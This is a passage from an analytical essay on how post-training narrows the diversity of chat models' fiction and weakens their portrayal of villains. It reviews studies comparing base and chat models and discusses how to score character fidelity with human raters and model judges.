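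- Claude Opus 4.1: 5 − 4 − 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25
- GLM-4.6: 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 0.75 = 3.35

The last term compensates for the extra chances of error in a longer part, but it also lets a model offset its mistakes by writing more turns. A single lapse of severity 1 lowers the score by 0.6 points, and four more turns would restore them. A base model that ends its story early would score lower, as would one that tells its story mostly in narration, because there are few turns to count. The researcher can drop this term if raters score the same number of words from every continuation.

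Scoring by deductions also has the weakness of favouring caution. If Nora is meant to be vengeful but chats about the weather while her brother signs, a rater looking only for contradictions might give her nearly full marks. Raters should therefore also say what in the text shows the motive. A villain who does nothing to show it would then get a low score, even without a clear lapse.

### Human raters and model judges

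Raters should not know who or what wrote a story. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) gave 556 people and 13 AI models passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau along with versions by GPT-4. Each passage had a correct author label, a wrong one, or none. Both the people and the models favoured text labelled as human-written, and the models did so more strongly.

Raters may recognise a chat model's stories even when the labels are hidden. A closing note that offers to revise the story reveals its source, so the researcher should remove such notes from the rated copy but keep a record of them. Smooth prose may also reveal the source. Asking raters to guess the source after they have scored each story would show how often they guess correctly.

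A model judge is cheaper than human raters but may give higher scores to polished prose. Tutone and colleagues collected blind ratings of 100 human stories and 100 AI stories. People scored the two groups similarly for creativity, with averages of 3.16 out of 5 for the human stories and 3.27 for the AI stories. The model judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a 5. Its ratings of how surprising the human stories were had almost no relation to people's ratings. A judge that scores this way would be of little use in comparing two chat-model Noras, because both would be at the top of the scale. The study measured creativity, though, and a judge given a specific list of traits to check may do better.

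Polish can affect a judge's scores even when the content stays the same. *LLM-REVal* (2025) had a language model reword human-written research papers without changing their content. Model reviewers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after 40% polishing. A researcher could run the same test on fiction by having a model tidy the prose of some base-model stories without changing any events. If the fidelity scores rose, the judge would be rewarding polish.

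A judge might also give villains lower scores simply because they are unkind, but Jun and colleagues have some evidence against this. Their text-generation method compares the model's next-token scores under the full character profile with its scores under a profile stripped of immoral traits, then amplifies the difference. In a small Qwen model, this raised the judge's fidelity score for immoral characters from 6.39 to 14.38. If the judge simply rewarded kindness, the score should have fallen.

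That test doesn't rule out the possibility that the judge lowers every villain's score by a fixed amount but still scores a villain higher when it improves. Human raters in the same study also gave immoral characters lower scores, which makes it less likely that the gap is an artifact of the judge. But the raters gave one combined score for fidelity and dialogue quality, and only one person rated each sample.

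Before using a judge on thousands of stories, the researcher should compare its scores with human scores separately for base and chat models, and for moral and immoral characters. The overall correlation could be good even if the judge makes serious errors in one of these four groups.

### The change in the moral gap

With F as a model's average fidelity score, the moral gap is

G = F(immoral) − F(moral)

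Villains may be harder to write for any model, so the useful figure is the change in the gap:

ΔG = G(chat) − G(base)

The table compares an invented base model with three possible chat models, using fidelity scores from 1 to 5.

| Model | Moral | Immoral | Gap, G | Change, ΔG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.6 | 2.4 | −0.2 | |
| Chat A | 2.0 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Chat B | 2.6 | 1.4 | −1.2 | −1.0 |
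| Chat C | 3.8 | 2.8 | −1.0 | −0.8 |

Chat A got worse at every kind of character, so its loss isn't specific to villains. Chat B lost fidelity only for immoral characters. Chat C's gap changed almost as much as Chat B's, but because post-training improved its moral characters more than its immoral ones. Its villains are better than the base model's, so it would be wrong to say it had lost them. The researcher should therefore report the four averages along with ΔG.

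Measuring the change in the gap also removes two simple kinds of judge bias. A judge might add 0.6 to every chat story for its polish and take 0.3 off every immoral character. The bonus raises both of the chat model's averages equally, so it disappears when the researcher subtracts one from the other. The penalty lowers both models' gaps equally, so it disappears when the researcher subtracts the base model's gap. A bias remains only if it depends on the combination of model and character, for example if the judge gives moral characters a larger bonus for polish than immoral ones. Scores at the top of the scale are also a problem, because a judge that gives every chat story a 5 would report no gap for the chat model.

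The opposite problem arises at the bottom of the scale if the base model writes every character so badly that all of them score close to 1, which makes its gap close to 0. Any gap in the chat model then looks like damage from post-training, even though there is no evidence that the base model could write a convincing villain. To find the score a story can get by luck, raters can score some of the base model's villain stories against the paragon's motive. If these mismatched stories score as well as the correctly matched ones, the base model isn't portraying its villains in any useful sense, and ΔG is meaningless for that pair of models.

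Pass rates on the coherence screen need the same breakdown by moral level. If 80% of the base model's paragon stories pass but only 40% of its villain stories do, the villain stories that pass may be the ones with the easiest villains to write. The base model's villains would then look better than they usually are, and the chat model's loss would look larger than it is.

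## What has been found about diversity in stories and poems

Researchers have mostly compared base and chat models on general variety, such as style, plot and emotional tone, and seldom on character. Most find that chat models write less varied stories and poems than the base models they came from, though studies that measure variety only among good pieces of writing sometimes find the opposite. This research shows which kinds of variety post-training reduces and at what stage, but it doesn't settle whether villains have disappeared from chat models' fiction.

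### Story continuations at four training stages

The most detailed comparison is *Narrative Flattening*, in which Li and colleagues followed the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model through its training. They used 3,353 human stories: 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, 230 from *Tell Me a Story* and 100 from StoryStar. They cut each story in four places, and each of the four checkpoints wrote five continuations from every cut. These are the results for the *New Yorker* stories:

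| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic unevenness | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Shortfall from human unevenness | | 8.0% | 15.1% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Sentences of surprise or curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Neutral sentences | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| Style variance, all stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
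| Style variance within a prompt (base = 1) | | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

RLVR changed almost nothing, so the narrowing happened during SFT and DPO. Within-prompt variance is the most useful measure for separating those two stages, because it measures only how much a model's five continuations of one opening differ from each other. It fell slightly at SFT and by more than half at DPO.

The average distance between two continuations rose to 1.14 times the base level at SFT, then fell to 0.73 times at DPO. Variance can fall while the average distance rises if a few extreme continuations disappear, so SFT seems to have removed some of the base model's most extreme continuations and left the ordinary ones about as different from each other as before. The base model's short continuations add noise to its figures, so the drop from SFT to DPO is the more reliable result.

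The base model's topic unevenness was already 8% below the human average on *New Yorker* stories. On *Tell Me a Story*, the base model and human stories both scored 0.098, and on StoryStar the base model scored 0.113 and human stories 0.110. The final chat model scored 0.081 and 0.085 on these two collections, so its whole shortfall there appeared after pretraining.

#### Hostility

The share of sentences that express conflict (anger, annoyance, disapproval or disgust) is the closest of these measures to villainy:

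| Stories | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| *Tell Me a Story* | 11.2% | 12.2% | 8.2% | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| StoryStar | 9.9% | 9.7% | 8.4% | 5.8% | 5.2% |

Li and colleagues emphasise the *New Yorker* result, a fall from about 47% to about 7.5%. But on those stories the base model's text looks degraded, and the instruction by itself changed the text's emotional tone. The other two rows are better evidence. In both, the base model wrote about as much conflict as the human authors, and the final chat model wrote roughly half as much as either.

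The chat model's characters are sad and worried at least as often as human authors' characters, but they are angry much less often. On *New Yorker* stories, 10.9% of the model's sentences expressed sadness or loss and 10.3% expressed fear or anxiety, compared with 8.6% and 8.0% in the human originals.

In a test on 1,000 sentences of literary prose, the classifier behind these figures found only 52% of the conflict sentences, and a third of the sentences it labelled as conflict were something else. Li and colleagues simulated these errors and found that a true gap of about 20 percentage points in emotional charge would look like a gap of 10, so they conclude that their results understate the flattening. Their conclusion holds if the classifier makes the same mistakes on human and model prose, which is plausible for the fluent chat model but doubtful for the base model's *New Yorker* text.

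Conflict is also a crude measure of villainy. A schemer like Mrs Aldous can isolate her lodger in neutral sentences that may not count as conflict, while a quarrel between two kind people would count. A halving of conflict is good evidence that the chat model writes less open hostility, but little evidence that it writes fewer schemers.

### Whether the model still follows the story

Human *New Yorker* stories differ greatly from the other two collections, so a model with wide across-story diversity should continue each kind differently. Li and colleagues measured the distance in style between collections with the maximum mean discrepancy, where 0 means no difference. The largest distance between two human collections was 0.61, while the distance between the final chat model's continuations of those same collections was 0.01.

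Emotional charge shows the same convergence, and here the published figures also include the base model. The gap between the most and least charged collection was 17.8 percentage points for human authors. The base model exaggerated this gap, but further training nearly erased it, taking it from about 46 points to 12 after SFT and under 4 after DPO.

One example from the paper shows how this can affect a character's motives. In a StoryStar story, two creatures that live in an atmosphere debate whether to intervene in a human crisis, partly to ensure their own survival. The human author's continuation has a plan that puts the rescue first and leaves the self-interest for later. The chat model writes "We save ourselves, and them", which settles the moral question in five words. Li and colleagues chose the example to illustrate their numbers, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

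The style result doesn't depend on the neural network that produced the embeddings. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with countable features, such as commas, word length and markers of dialogue. On these features, the final chat model's variance from story to story was 0.73 times the human level. This is a smaller loss than in the table above, where the ratio was 0.52.

### Three other model families

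Li and colleagues ran the base and final chat versions of three other models on the same task. The table gives affective charge (conflict plus surprise and curiosity) and style variance relative to human authors. The human percentages vary a little because each model family covered a different subset of the stories.

| Model | Stories | Charge: human | Charge: base → chat | Style variance: base → chat |
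|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | *New Yorker* | 41.0% | 67.6% → 38.9% | 0.41 → 0.30 |
| | *Tell Me a Story* | 25.4% | 43.8% → 29.1% | 0.42 → 0.51 |
| | StoryStar | 22.6% | 30.0% → 28.6% | 0.82 → 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | *New Yorker* | 37.2% | 68.4% → 35.3% | 0.39 → 0.41 |
| | *Tell Me a Story* | 25.4% | 58.4% → 55.9% | 0.75 → 1.35 |
| | StoryStar | 22.6% | 57.2% → 55.8% | 0.54 → 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 12B | *New Yorker* | 33.1% | 55.1% → 32.8% | 0.47 → 0.09 |
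| | *Tell Me a Story* | 25.4% | 48.0% → 27.9% | 0.67 → 0.29 |
| | StoryStar | 22.6% | 46.9% → 24.9% | 0.63 → 0.28 |

Charge fell in all nine comparisons, which Li and colleagues rightly treat as their most general result. Topic unevenness also fell in all nine, though for Gemma the change was sometimes as small as 0.001. Some of the falls in charge were also tiny. It is unclear how much of each fall came from the change of prompt, because only Olmo was checked with a plain-text instruction.

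Two of the more striking Olmo results don't hold for the models in this table. The Olmo base model's style varied about six times as much as human authors' did on *New Yorker* stories, but every base model here varied less than human authors. Llama's chat version was also more varied in style than its base model on two of the three collections, with almost no change on the third. Overall, these models lost much less stylistic variety than Olmo did, and lost it less consistently.

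#### Flattening or editing

Someone could object that post-training merely cuts melodrama, smooths out erratic passages and keeps the style consistent, as a good editor does. The Olmo base model's *New Yorker* continuations were overwrought and needed that kind of editing.

Li and colleagues reply that an editor would bring the base model's text closer to human fiction, but the final Olmo model overshot the human level and ended up far too neutral. They add that the chat model's writing differs most from stories in *The New Yorker*, which are professionally edited.

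The first reply works for Olmo but not for the other model families. On *New Yorker* stories, the chat versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma all ended within about two points of the human level of charge, and on the other collections they stayed above it. For those models, the change in emotional tone looks much more like what the objection describes. The second reply is stronger because it compares the chat model directly with human text, though the magazine's variety may come more from its many authors than from its editors.

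Neither reply addresses quality, since nobody rated the stories. The within-prompt results are harder to explain as editing, because DPO made stories from the same prompt more alike, and an editor who improved five drafts of a story would not normally do that.

### Stories written from a premise

Peeperkorn and colleagues compared five matched pairs on premises from an online writing forum. They also followed two 7-billion-parameter Olmo models from earlier generations through post-training. Diversity fell at SFT, then more steeply at DPO, and RLVR had little effect. These models are smaller and older than the one in *Narrative Flattening*, and the stories and measures are different, which makes the agreement about DPO somewhat more convincing.

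Two of their measures, precision and recall, represent each story as a point in a space of meanings, with one region around the human stories and another around the model's. Precision is the share of the model's stories that fall inside the human region, and recall is the share of human stories that fall inside the model's region. Post-training raised precision and lowered recall, so the chat models more reliably wrote something that resembled a human story but covered fewer of the kinds of story that humans had written.

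Thennal D K and Hatzel compared ten chat models with human writers on 44 premises from the same online forum. They dropped the Olmo base model because it was incoherent, so they could compare only the later training stages. Their judge picked which of two stories was closer to a third. When one of the two came from the same writer or model as the third, the judge would pick it half the time if stories from the same source were no more alike than stories from different sources.

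For most of the larger chat models, the judge chose the same model's story 80% to 90% of the time. The figure for humans as a group was 31%. The SFT version of the small Olmo model had the lowest figure of any model, 63%, and the DPO and reinforcement-learning versions of that Olmo model were more repetitive.

The human figure is below 50% because a human story was usually closer to a model's story than to another human's. If human stories are points scattered around a centre, at an average squared distance of σ² from it, the average squared distance between two independent stories is 2σ². A story at the centre is therefore closer, on average, to a human story than another human story is. Thennal D K and Hatzel conclude that the leading chat models write something close to this central story. Each one could pass as a typical human story, and a reader would notice how alike they are only after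 reading several.

Thennal D K and Hatzel showed models all the earlier stories and asked for something as different as possible, but the results still resembled each other far more than they resembled human stories. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 cut the SFT model's self-similarity from 99% to 77% but hardly affected the DPO and reinforcement-learning versions. Changing the sampling settings may therefore not recover much variety after DPO.

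### Poems judged for originality

West and Potts asked people to judge the writing, which is unusual. They generated four-line poems on everyday subjects with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and two chat models made from it, Meta's own and Tulu 3. For each of four subjects, they entered five poems from each model in three separate contests, for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. People compared the poems in pairs, making 720 comparisons in all.

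| Model | Originality wins | Pleasantness wins | Preference wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta's chat model | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The base model's winning poem about coffee describes adenosine, receptors and neurotransmitters going insane, while the chat models' poems describe rich aromas and the arrival of morning.

The base model supplied a third of the poems, so it would win all four originality contests by luck about once in 81 tries. That is decent evidence, though the study was very small. However, only each model's best poem counts in these contests, which favours a model whose output varies widely in quality. The results are therefore relevant to a poet who generates many drafts and keeps one, but they don't describe the average draft. The base model's poems had a median rank of 10.5 out of 15 for preference.

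The mix of poems in each contest may also have helped the base model. Ten of the fifteen came from two chat models that write in much the same style, so a base-model poem would seem original partly by contrast. A contest between base-model poems and human ones would be a harder test.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One Fish, Two Fish, but Not the Whole Sea*, found less conceptual diversity in aligned models than in the models they were built from. The study looked at how models relate concepts to each other, so it supports the idea that the narrowing affects more than prose style, but it isn't evidence about fiction.

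### Base and chat models writing together

If chat models have lost variety that their base models still have, combining the two during generation should restore some of it. Peeperkorn and colleagues tried the simplest version of this. At each step, they kept only the tokens that made up the top 95% of the chat model's probability, then averaged the two models' log-probabilities for those tokens. Diversity among stories from the same prompt rose modestly for four of the five model pairs, and the stories stayed as close to human ones as before.

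The gains were probably modest because the chat model still determined which words were candidates. If it gives almost no probability to the word that would begin a threat, that word is cut before the base model's probabilities are mixed in. Peeperkorn and colleagues also tried mixing the probabilities before cutting the list of candidates, which gave more diversity but often produced poor text.

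Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, switch between a base model and a chat model while generating a text. In their best version, the chat model writes the punctuation and formatting. For everything else, the base model writes the next word if it gives no single word a high probability, and otherwise the chat model writes it.

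They first measured the two models separately on real chat requests. On average, ten answers from the Llama 3 8B base model fell into 8.1 groups with different meanings, and ten from the chat model fell into 2.6. But a model trained to predict human ratings gave the base model's answers an average score of 1.3 and the chat model's 7.6. Base models often fail to answer a bare request, and ten different failures would count as ten different meanings, so 8.1 is not a good estimate of how many useful answers the base model could give.

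The joint system combined diversity with quality better than either model alone. On a story-writing task, it also produced more varied turning points and emotional arcs than the chat model at similar quality, although quality there meant the probability the chat model assigned to the text.

A control experiment by Wang and colleagues gives better evidence of where the variety comes from. They replaced the base model with a second chat model and kept the same rule for taking turns. On a measure that combines diversity and quality, the pair of chat models scored 0.01 and the base–chat pair scored 0.47. Switching between two models isn't enough to produce the higher score, so the base model must contribute something the second chat model lacked. It contributed most near the start of each text, where a story usually settles who its characters are.

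A later study, *CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026), ran the same joint method on several models and found a weaker effect on stories. One score was the average distance between story embeddings. For the other, a language model reduced each story to a graph of characters and events, with the names removed, and estimated how many changes would turn one graph into another.

| Model | Embedding distance: chat → joint | Plot distance: chat → joint |
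|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.309 → 0.255 | 0.366 → 0.374 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.290 → 0.348 | 0.442 → 0.476 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.250 → 0.259 | 0.416 → 0.370 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.399 → 0.265 | 0.453 → 0.395 |

Joint writing improved both scores for only one of the four models. The disagreement may come partly from the settings, since Wang and colleagues compare ranges of settings while this table has one result for each model. The two studies also used mostly different models.

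Sahu and colleagues had more success with further training. They generated 12,000 texts with the joint method, marked the parts the base model had written, and trained the chat models on the result. Llama's plot distance rose from 0.366 to 0.545, and human judges found its stories more creative than the original chat model's in 70% of comparisons. The retrained model's score for relevance to the prompt fell from 3.99 to 3.39 out of 5, so some of the new variety may come from following the request less closely. The study has no results for the base models alone, so it doesn't show how much of the base models' range the new training recovered.

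### Earlier results from GPT-3 and Llama 2

Researchers were already arguing about loss of diversity before developers released checkpoints from every training stage. Padmakumar and He (2024), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, had people write with versions of GPT-3 and found that the instruction-tuned version made their texts more alike. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF, the older method based on predicted human ratings, reduced diversity compared with SFT. Le Bronnec and colleagues (2024) found a loss in the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Peeperkorn and colleagues cite this result to argue that the problem isn't confined to small models.

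The AI safety company Conjecture published a dissenting result in a 2023 post titled *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. Mode collapse means that a model gives nearly the same answer every time. Conjecture reported more mode collapse in text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 version trained by imitation, than in its successor text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

This is a good reason not to blame one training algorithm. It is weaker evidence against human preferences as the cause, because OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 partly on model answers that human raters had given the top score, which is another way of training on preferences. OpenAI's models were also closed, so outsiders could not follow a single model through each stage of training, as they now can with Olmo.

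### Why some studies find the opposite

Two more recent studies conclude that post-training helps. When Shypula and colleagues multiplied diversity by quality, the Llama 3.1 base model went from well ahead of Tulu 3 to behind it. In *Measuring LLM Novelty as the Frontier of Original and High-Quality Output*, Padmakumar, Yueh-Han and colleagues (2025) combined the share of word sequences that don't occur in the training data with a quality score. According to Thennal D K and Hatzel, Padmakumar's team found that post-training raised novelty above the average human level.

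Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies counted. Suppose a base model writes ten stories about Nora Pell, each with a different motive, but only three are worth reading. A chat model's ten stories are all worth reading, but seven share one motive and the other three each have a different one. The base model has the wider range if every story counts, with ten motives to four, but the chat model does if only stories worth reading count, with four motives to three.

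| What the researcher counts | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Motives in all ten stories | 10 | 4 |
| Motives in all the good stories | 3 | 4 |
| Motives in three good stories, on average | 3 | 1.9 |

The base model does better than the chat model in the first and last rows and worse in the middle row. These results don't conflict, because each row uses a different measure. Shypula and colleagues use a measure close to the one in the middle row, but a study of lost range needs the one in the last row.

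Novelty is also different from diversity, since a model that wrote the same startling story a hundred times would score very well for originality compared with its training data but have no diversity. Results also depend on how novelty and quality scores are combined. Padmakumar and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which is 2ab/(a + b) for scores a and b and stays low if either score is low. If 80% of a base model's word sequences were new and its quality were 0.2, it would score 0.32. A chat model with 50% new sequences and a quality of 0.8 would score 0.62, even though its text is less original.

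When researchers measure originality without accounting for quality, the result can reverse. Thennal D K and Hatzel cite another study from 2025, *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, which also measured originality by looking for word sequences in existing text. It found that alignment lowered the score considerably, and that professional authors scored 66% higher than language models. Thennal D K and Hatzel add that two later papers advise against using such counts to measure creativity, because the counts don't match experts' judgements.

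Differences in the prompts explain some of the remaining disagreement. Li and colleagues gave their models at least 40% of a human story, Peeperkorn and colleagues gave 20 tokens, and West and Potts gave only an instruction. When the prompt contains less of a story, every model has more room to vary, and more of the base model's variety may come from failing to do the task.

Results also vary by model. Llama 3.1 8B, with Meta's own post-training, has repeatedly been the exception in story tests. Peeperkorn and colleagues found that it lost the least diversity and benefited least from adding the base model back, and Li and colleagues found that its style became more varied. Yet it did badly when West and Potts asked models for random numbers between 0 and 10, a test in which Meta's chat models answered "7" most of the time. A model can evidently become very predictable in one task and keep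 much of its variety in another, so results from random numbers or poems are a poor guide to how a particular model will write villains.

The evidence that chat models vary less than base models when they continue or write a story is strong for Olmo and fairly good for other model families. The contrary studies mostly show that many of base models' attempts fail, which is also true.

### What causes the narrowing

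Li and colleagues list several possible causes and don't claim to know which is right. Judges may prefer conventional stories. The example answers used in SFT may contain too much practical prose, and its style may carry over into fiction. RLVR, which trains models on checkable tasks, might favour simpler story structures, but it changed so little in their results that this looks like the least likely cause.

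Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) give the most developed explanation in *Verbalized Sampling*. They argue that the annotators who judge the answers systematically prefer familiar text, and that this preference is a pervasive cause of mode collapse. A short calculation shows how the preference could have this effect.

Training that maximises a reward r(y), minus β times the KL distance from the starting model, has a known best solution. The new probability of a text y is proportional to

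p(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where p(y) is its probability under the starting model. DPO aims at the same solution. Now suppose that judges reward a text's real quality, q(y), but also give a small bonus for familiarity, α log p(y). Substituting the sum for r(y) gives

p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(y)/β)

The familiarity bonus raises the original probabilities to a power greater than 1. Lowering the temperature does the same, but the bonus's effect is built into the weights and applies to whole texts instead of single tokens.

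Suppose a starting model makes Nora protective in 50% of its stories, greedy in 30% and vengeful in 20%, and all the stories are equally good. To keep the sum simple, treat each motive as a single text. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the power is 3:

| Motive | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Protective | 50% | 78% |
| Greedy | 30% | 17% |
| Vengeful | 20% | 5% |

The vengeful Nora nearly disappears, although no judge disliked her. She was only less common to begin with.

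Several findings fit this account. In three generations of Olmo, diversity among responses to the same prompt fell most at DPO, the training stage that uses judges' preferences. In West and Potts's random-number test, "7" was already the base model's most common answer, and post-training greatly widened its lead. In their poetry contests, people's preferences had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. These correlations are weak and come from a few dozen poems, but training on such preferences would produce more pleasant poems without making them more original.

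*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) examines the details that recur in model fiction. According to Li and colleagues' summary, Hamilton and Mimno traced the repeated names, settings and professions to preference data rather than pretraining text. If the name Elias were overused because it was common in the pretraining data, the base model would overuse it too, and comparing it with the chat model would show no difference.

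Repeated names are also hard to remove. In the stories Sahu and colleagues collected from Llama, about 18% of the names in each group of stories were unique, and having the base model co-write the stories did not change that. Further training on co-written text raised the share to 37%.

A preference for the familiar doesn't explain everything, however, because it should make whatever the base model writes most often even more common. When the Olmo base model continued stories from *Tell Me a Story*, 33% of its sentences expressed surprise or curiosity and 29% were neutral. After post-training, 14% expressed surprise or curiosity and 40% were neutral. Sentences of the more common kind lost over half their share, so something else must have made them rarer. Either the judges disliked such sentences, or the training examples contained few of them.

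The timing suggests that the SFT examples were at least partly responsible for these declines. On the same stories, surprise and curiosity had already fallen to 16% after SFT, and conflict had fallen from 12% to 8%, before the model was trained on any preference pairs. Judges' tastes could still have had an indirect influence, because older chat models, already trained on human preferences, wrote some of Olmo's SFT examples.

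## What has been found about villains and immoral characters

Chat models portray immoral characters less faithfully than moral ones, and the gap appears in every model that the two main studies tested. One of those studies compared training stages of one Olmo model and found that the gap widened sharply at DPO. No published study appears to have scored a base model on villains, so nobody yet knows how much of the gap existed before post-training.

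### Heroes, egoists and villains in the chat models of 2025

Yi and colleagues drew the 800 characters in their villain benchmark from a larger set of about 54,600 portrayals. For each moral level, the table shows the chat models' average score, how many of the level's 200 characters are labeled "manipulative", and how common the level is in the larger set.

| Moral level | Mean fidelity | Labelled manipulative | Share of larger set |
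|---|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 | 0 | 23.6% |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 | 6 | 46.3% |
| Egoists | 2.71 | 135 | 27.5% |
| Villains | 2.62 | 154 | 2.6% |

The largest drop, 0.43 points, is between flawed but good people and egoists. Egoists score almost as badly as villains, although they don't set out to harm anyone. The third column shows that manipulative characters are rare among the good and very common among both egoists and villains, so the models may have more trouble with manipulation than with malice.

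Each point the judge deducts for a lapse lowers the score by about half a point. The drop in average score from paragons to villains therefore equals roughly one extra deducted point per character, a modest difference. Individual villains vary much more. Francis Begbie, the violent and impulsive bully of *Trainspotting*, had an average penalty of only 1.29, while Kate, the cold schemer of *East of Eden*, had 3.70. A model that plays schemers as shouters, as Claude Opus 4.1 did with Maeve, would lose few points playing Begbie. This comparison is only suggestive, because the dataset labels both Begbie and Kate manipulative.

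The averages for single traits are less clear. Among villains, hypocritical (3.55) and deceitful (3.54) characters had the highest penalties, which fits the idea that models avoid dishonesty. But even among the paragons, loyal characters had a penalty of 3.43, slightly higher than the 3.39 for manipulative villains.

As evidence that safety training is the cause, Yi and colleagues cite Anthropic's models, which they regard as strongly aligned. These models rank near the top of a popular chatbot leaderboard but between 10th and 16th out of 18 at playing villains. A low villain score can also come from weak role-play in general, so the fall in score from paragons to villains is a better guide, and Anthropic's models don't stand out on that measure. With reasoning switched off, the fall was 0.75 points for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.72 for Grok 4 Fast, 0.71 for Qwen3 Max, 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.5,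 0.61 for DeepSeek V3.1 and 0.59 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The decline was about the same whether the prompt addressed the model as the character or as someone playing a role. Villains scored 2.59 without reasoning and 2.57 with it, so letting models reason before they answered didn't help. The study had no base models, so it can't show that safety training caused the decline. Nobody appears to have published scores for 2026 models on the same benchmark.

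### The same characters with their morals reversed

Jun and colleagues built 211 character profiles, 109 of them from well-known films, dramas and animations and 102 invented. The set contains 106 moral and 105 immoral characters. Five open chat models played them in scenes of 18 turns with three characters each, and a scene counted as immoral if at least two of its characters were. GPT-4o judged each scene for character fidelity, human-like behaviour and storyline quality. These are the averages of the three scores:

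| Model | Moral scenes | Immoral scenes | Moral gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 24.88 | 18.88 | −6.00 |
| Qwen3 235B | 38.06 | 29.66 | −8.40 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 35.04 | 29.15 | −5.89 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 26.81 | 20.28 | −6.53 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 44.82 | 35.60 | −9.22 |

The gap between the scores for moral and immoral characters is larger in points for the two strongest models, but as a share of the moral score it is similar across models, at 17% to 24%. Human raters also scored immoral characters lower. On a five-point scale, they gave Qwen3 8B 3.19 for moral characters and 2.69 for immoral ones, and they gave Mistral Small 3.63 and 3.39.

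Scores fell most steeply when more of the characters in a scene had immoral goals or an immoral outlook. Surface traits such as extraversion made much less difference. A model can evidently make a villain as talkative or withdrawn as the profile requires but still give the villain the wrong aims.

Moral and immoral characters differ in many ways besides morality, so Jun and colleagues also reversed the morals of existing characters. Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote everything in each profile except personal details, keeping the length and style the same.

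| Profiles | Qwen3 235B | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Moral, original | 38.06 | 44.82 |
| Moral, rewritten as immoral | 15.89 | 24.93 |
| Immoral, original | 29.66 | 35.60 |
| Immoral, rewritten as moral | 33.13 | 37.39 |

Rewriting moral characters as immoral lowered Qwen3's score by 22.17 points and DeepSeek's by 19.89, while rewriting immoral characters as moral raised their scores by only 3.47 and 1.79. Qwen3 scored 15.89 on the rewritten villains and 29.66 on the original ones. These scores would be about equal if morality alone determined them, so the rewriting itself must account for some of the drop.

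A rough calculation separates the two effects by assuming that immorality lowers a score by m and that rewriting a profile, in either direction, lowers it by r. For Qwen3, m + r = 22.17 and m − r = 3.47, so m is about 13 and r about 9. For DeepSeek, m is about 11 and r about 9. On this estimate, immorality lowers scores more than rewriting does, but rewriting still accounts for over two-fifths of the sharp drop. Rewriting may lower scores because personal details left over from the old profile no longer suit the new character. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also a chat model, and it may have written crude villains for the other models to play.

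When a moral character's goal was replaced with an immoral one, the score fell by 12.11 points for Qwen3 and 14.70 for DeepSeek. Because nothing else in the profile changed, Jun and colleagues attribute a substantial part of the gap to morality itself. But the edit also makes the profile contradict itself, and a gentle, generous man with a murderous goal is harder to play than either a saint or a murderer. Giving an immoral character a moral goal, which also creates a contradiction, raised the scores by only 0.33 and 1.15 points. The Nora Pell openings avoid this problem because the sentences before the motive suit all four versions of her.

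### From SFT to DPO in one Olmo model

The most informative result for tracing a loss to post-training comes from Olmo 3.1 32B. Jun and colleagues ran the same test on its checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR:

| Score | Characters | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character fidelity | Moral | 15.88 | 16.67 | 15.24 |
| | Immoral | 13.44 | 7.01 | 7.58 |
| | Moral gap | −2.44 | −9.66 | −7.66 |
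| Average of all three scores | Moral | 19.70 | 25.42 | 26.81 |
| | Immoral | 15.37 | 17.79 | 20.28 |
| | Moral gap | −4.33 | −7.63 | −6.53 |

The paper reports the average gap after SFT as −4.53, but the two averages it is calculated from differ by 4.33, so the table uses 4.33.

Between SFT and DPO, the moral gap in character fidelity changed by −7.22 points. Immoral characters accounted for 6.43 points of this change, as their fidelity fell by almost half, while moral characters gained 0.79. The gap in the average score changed by −3.30 points (−3.10 with the printed figure). It widened because moral scenes improved by 5.72 points, while immoral scenes improved by only 2.42.

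Storyline quality in the immoral scenes rose from 26.66 to 39.95 at the DPO stage, while the villains became less like their profiles. Someone who read only for the plot might think that DPO had improved the model's villains.

RLVR did little to fix this. The fidelity gap narrowed by 2.00 points, but 1.43 came from lower fidelity for moral characters and only 0.57 from higher fidelity for immoral ones. At the end of training, the gap was still 5.22 points wider than at the SFT stage. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) offers a possible reason for the decline in moral characters. It compared models with and without RLVR on mathematics problems and found that RLVR could weaken an assigned persona, because rewarding correct answers favours a standard way of solving the problem.

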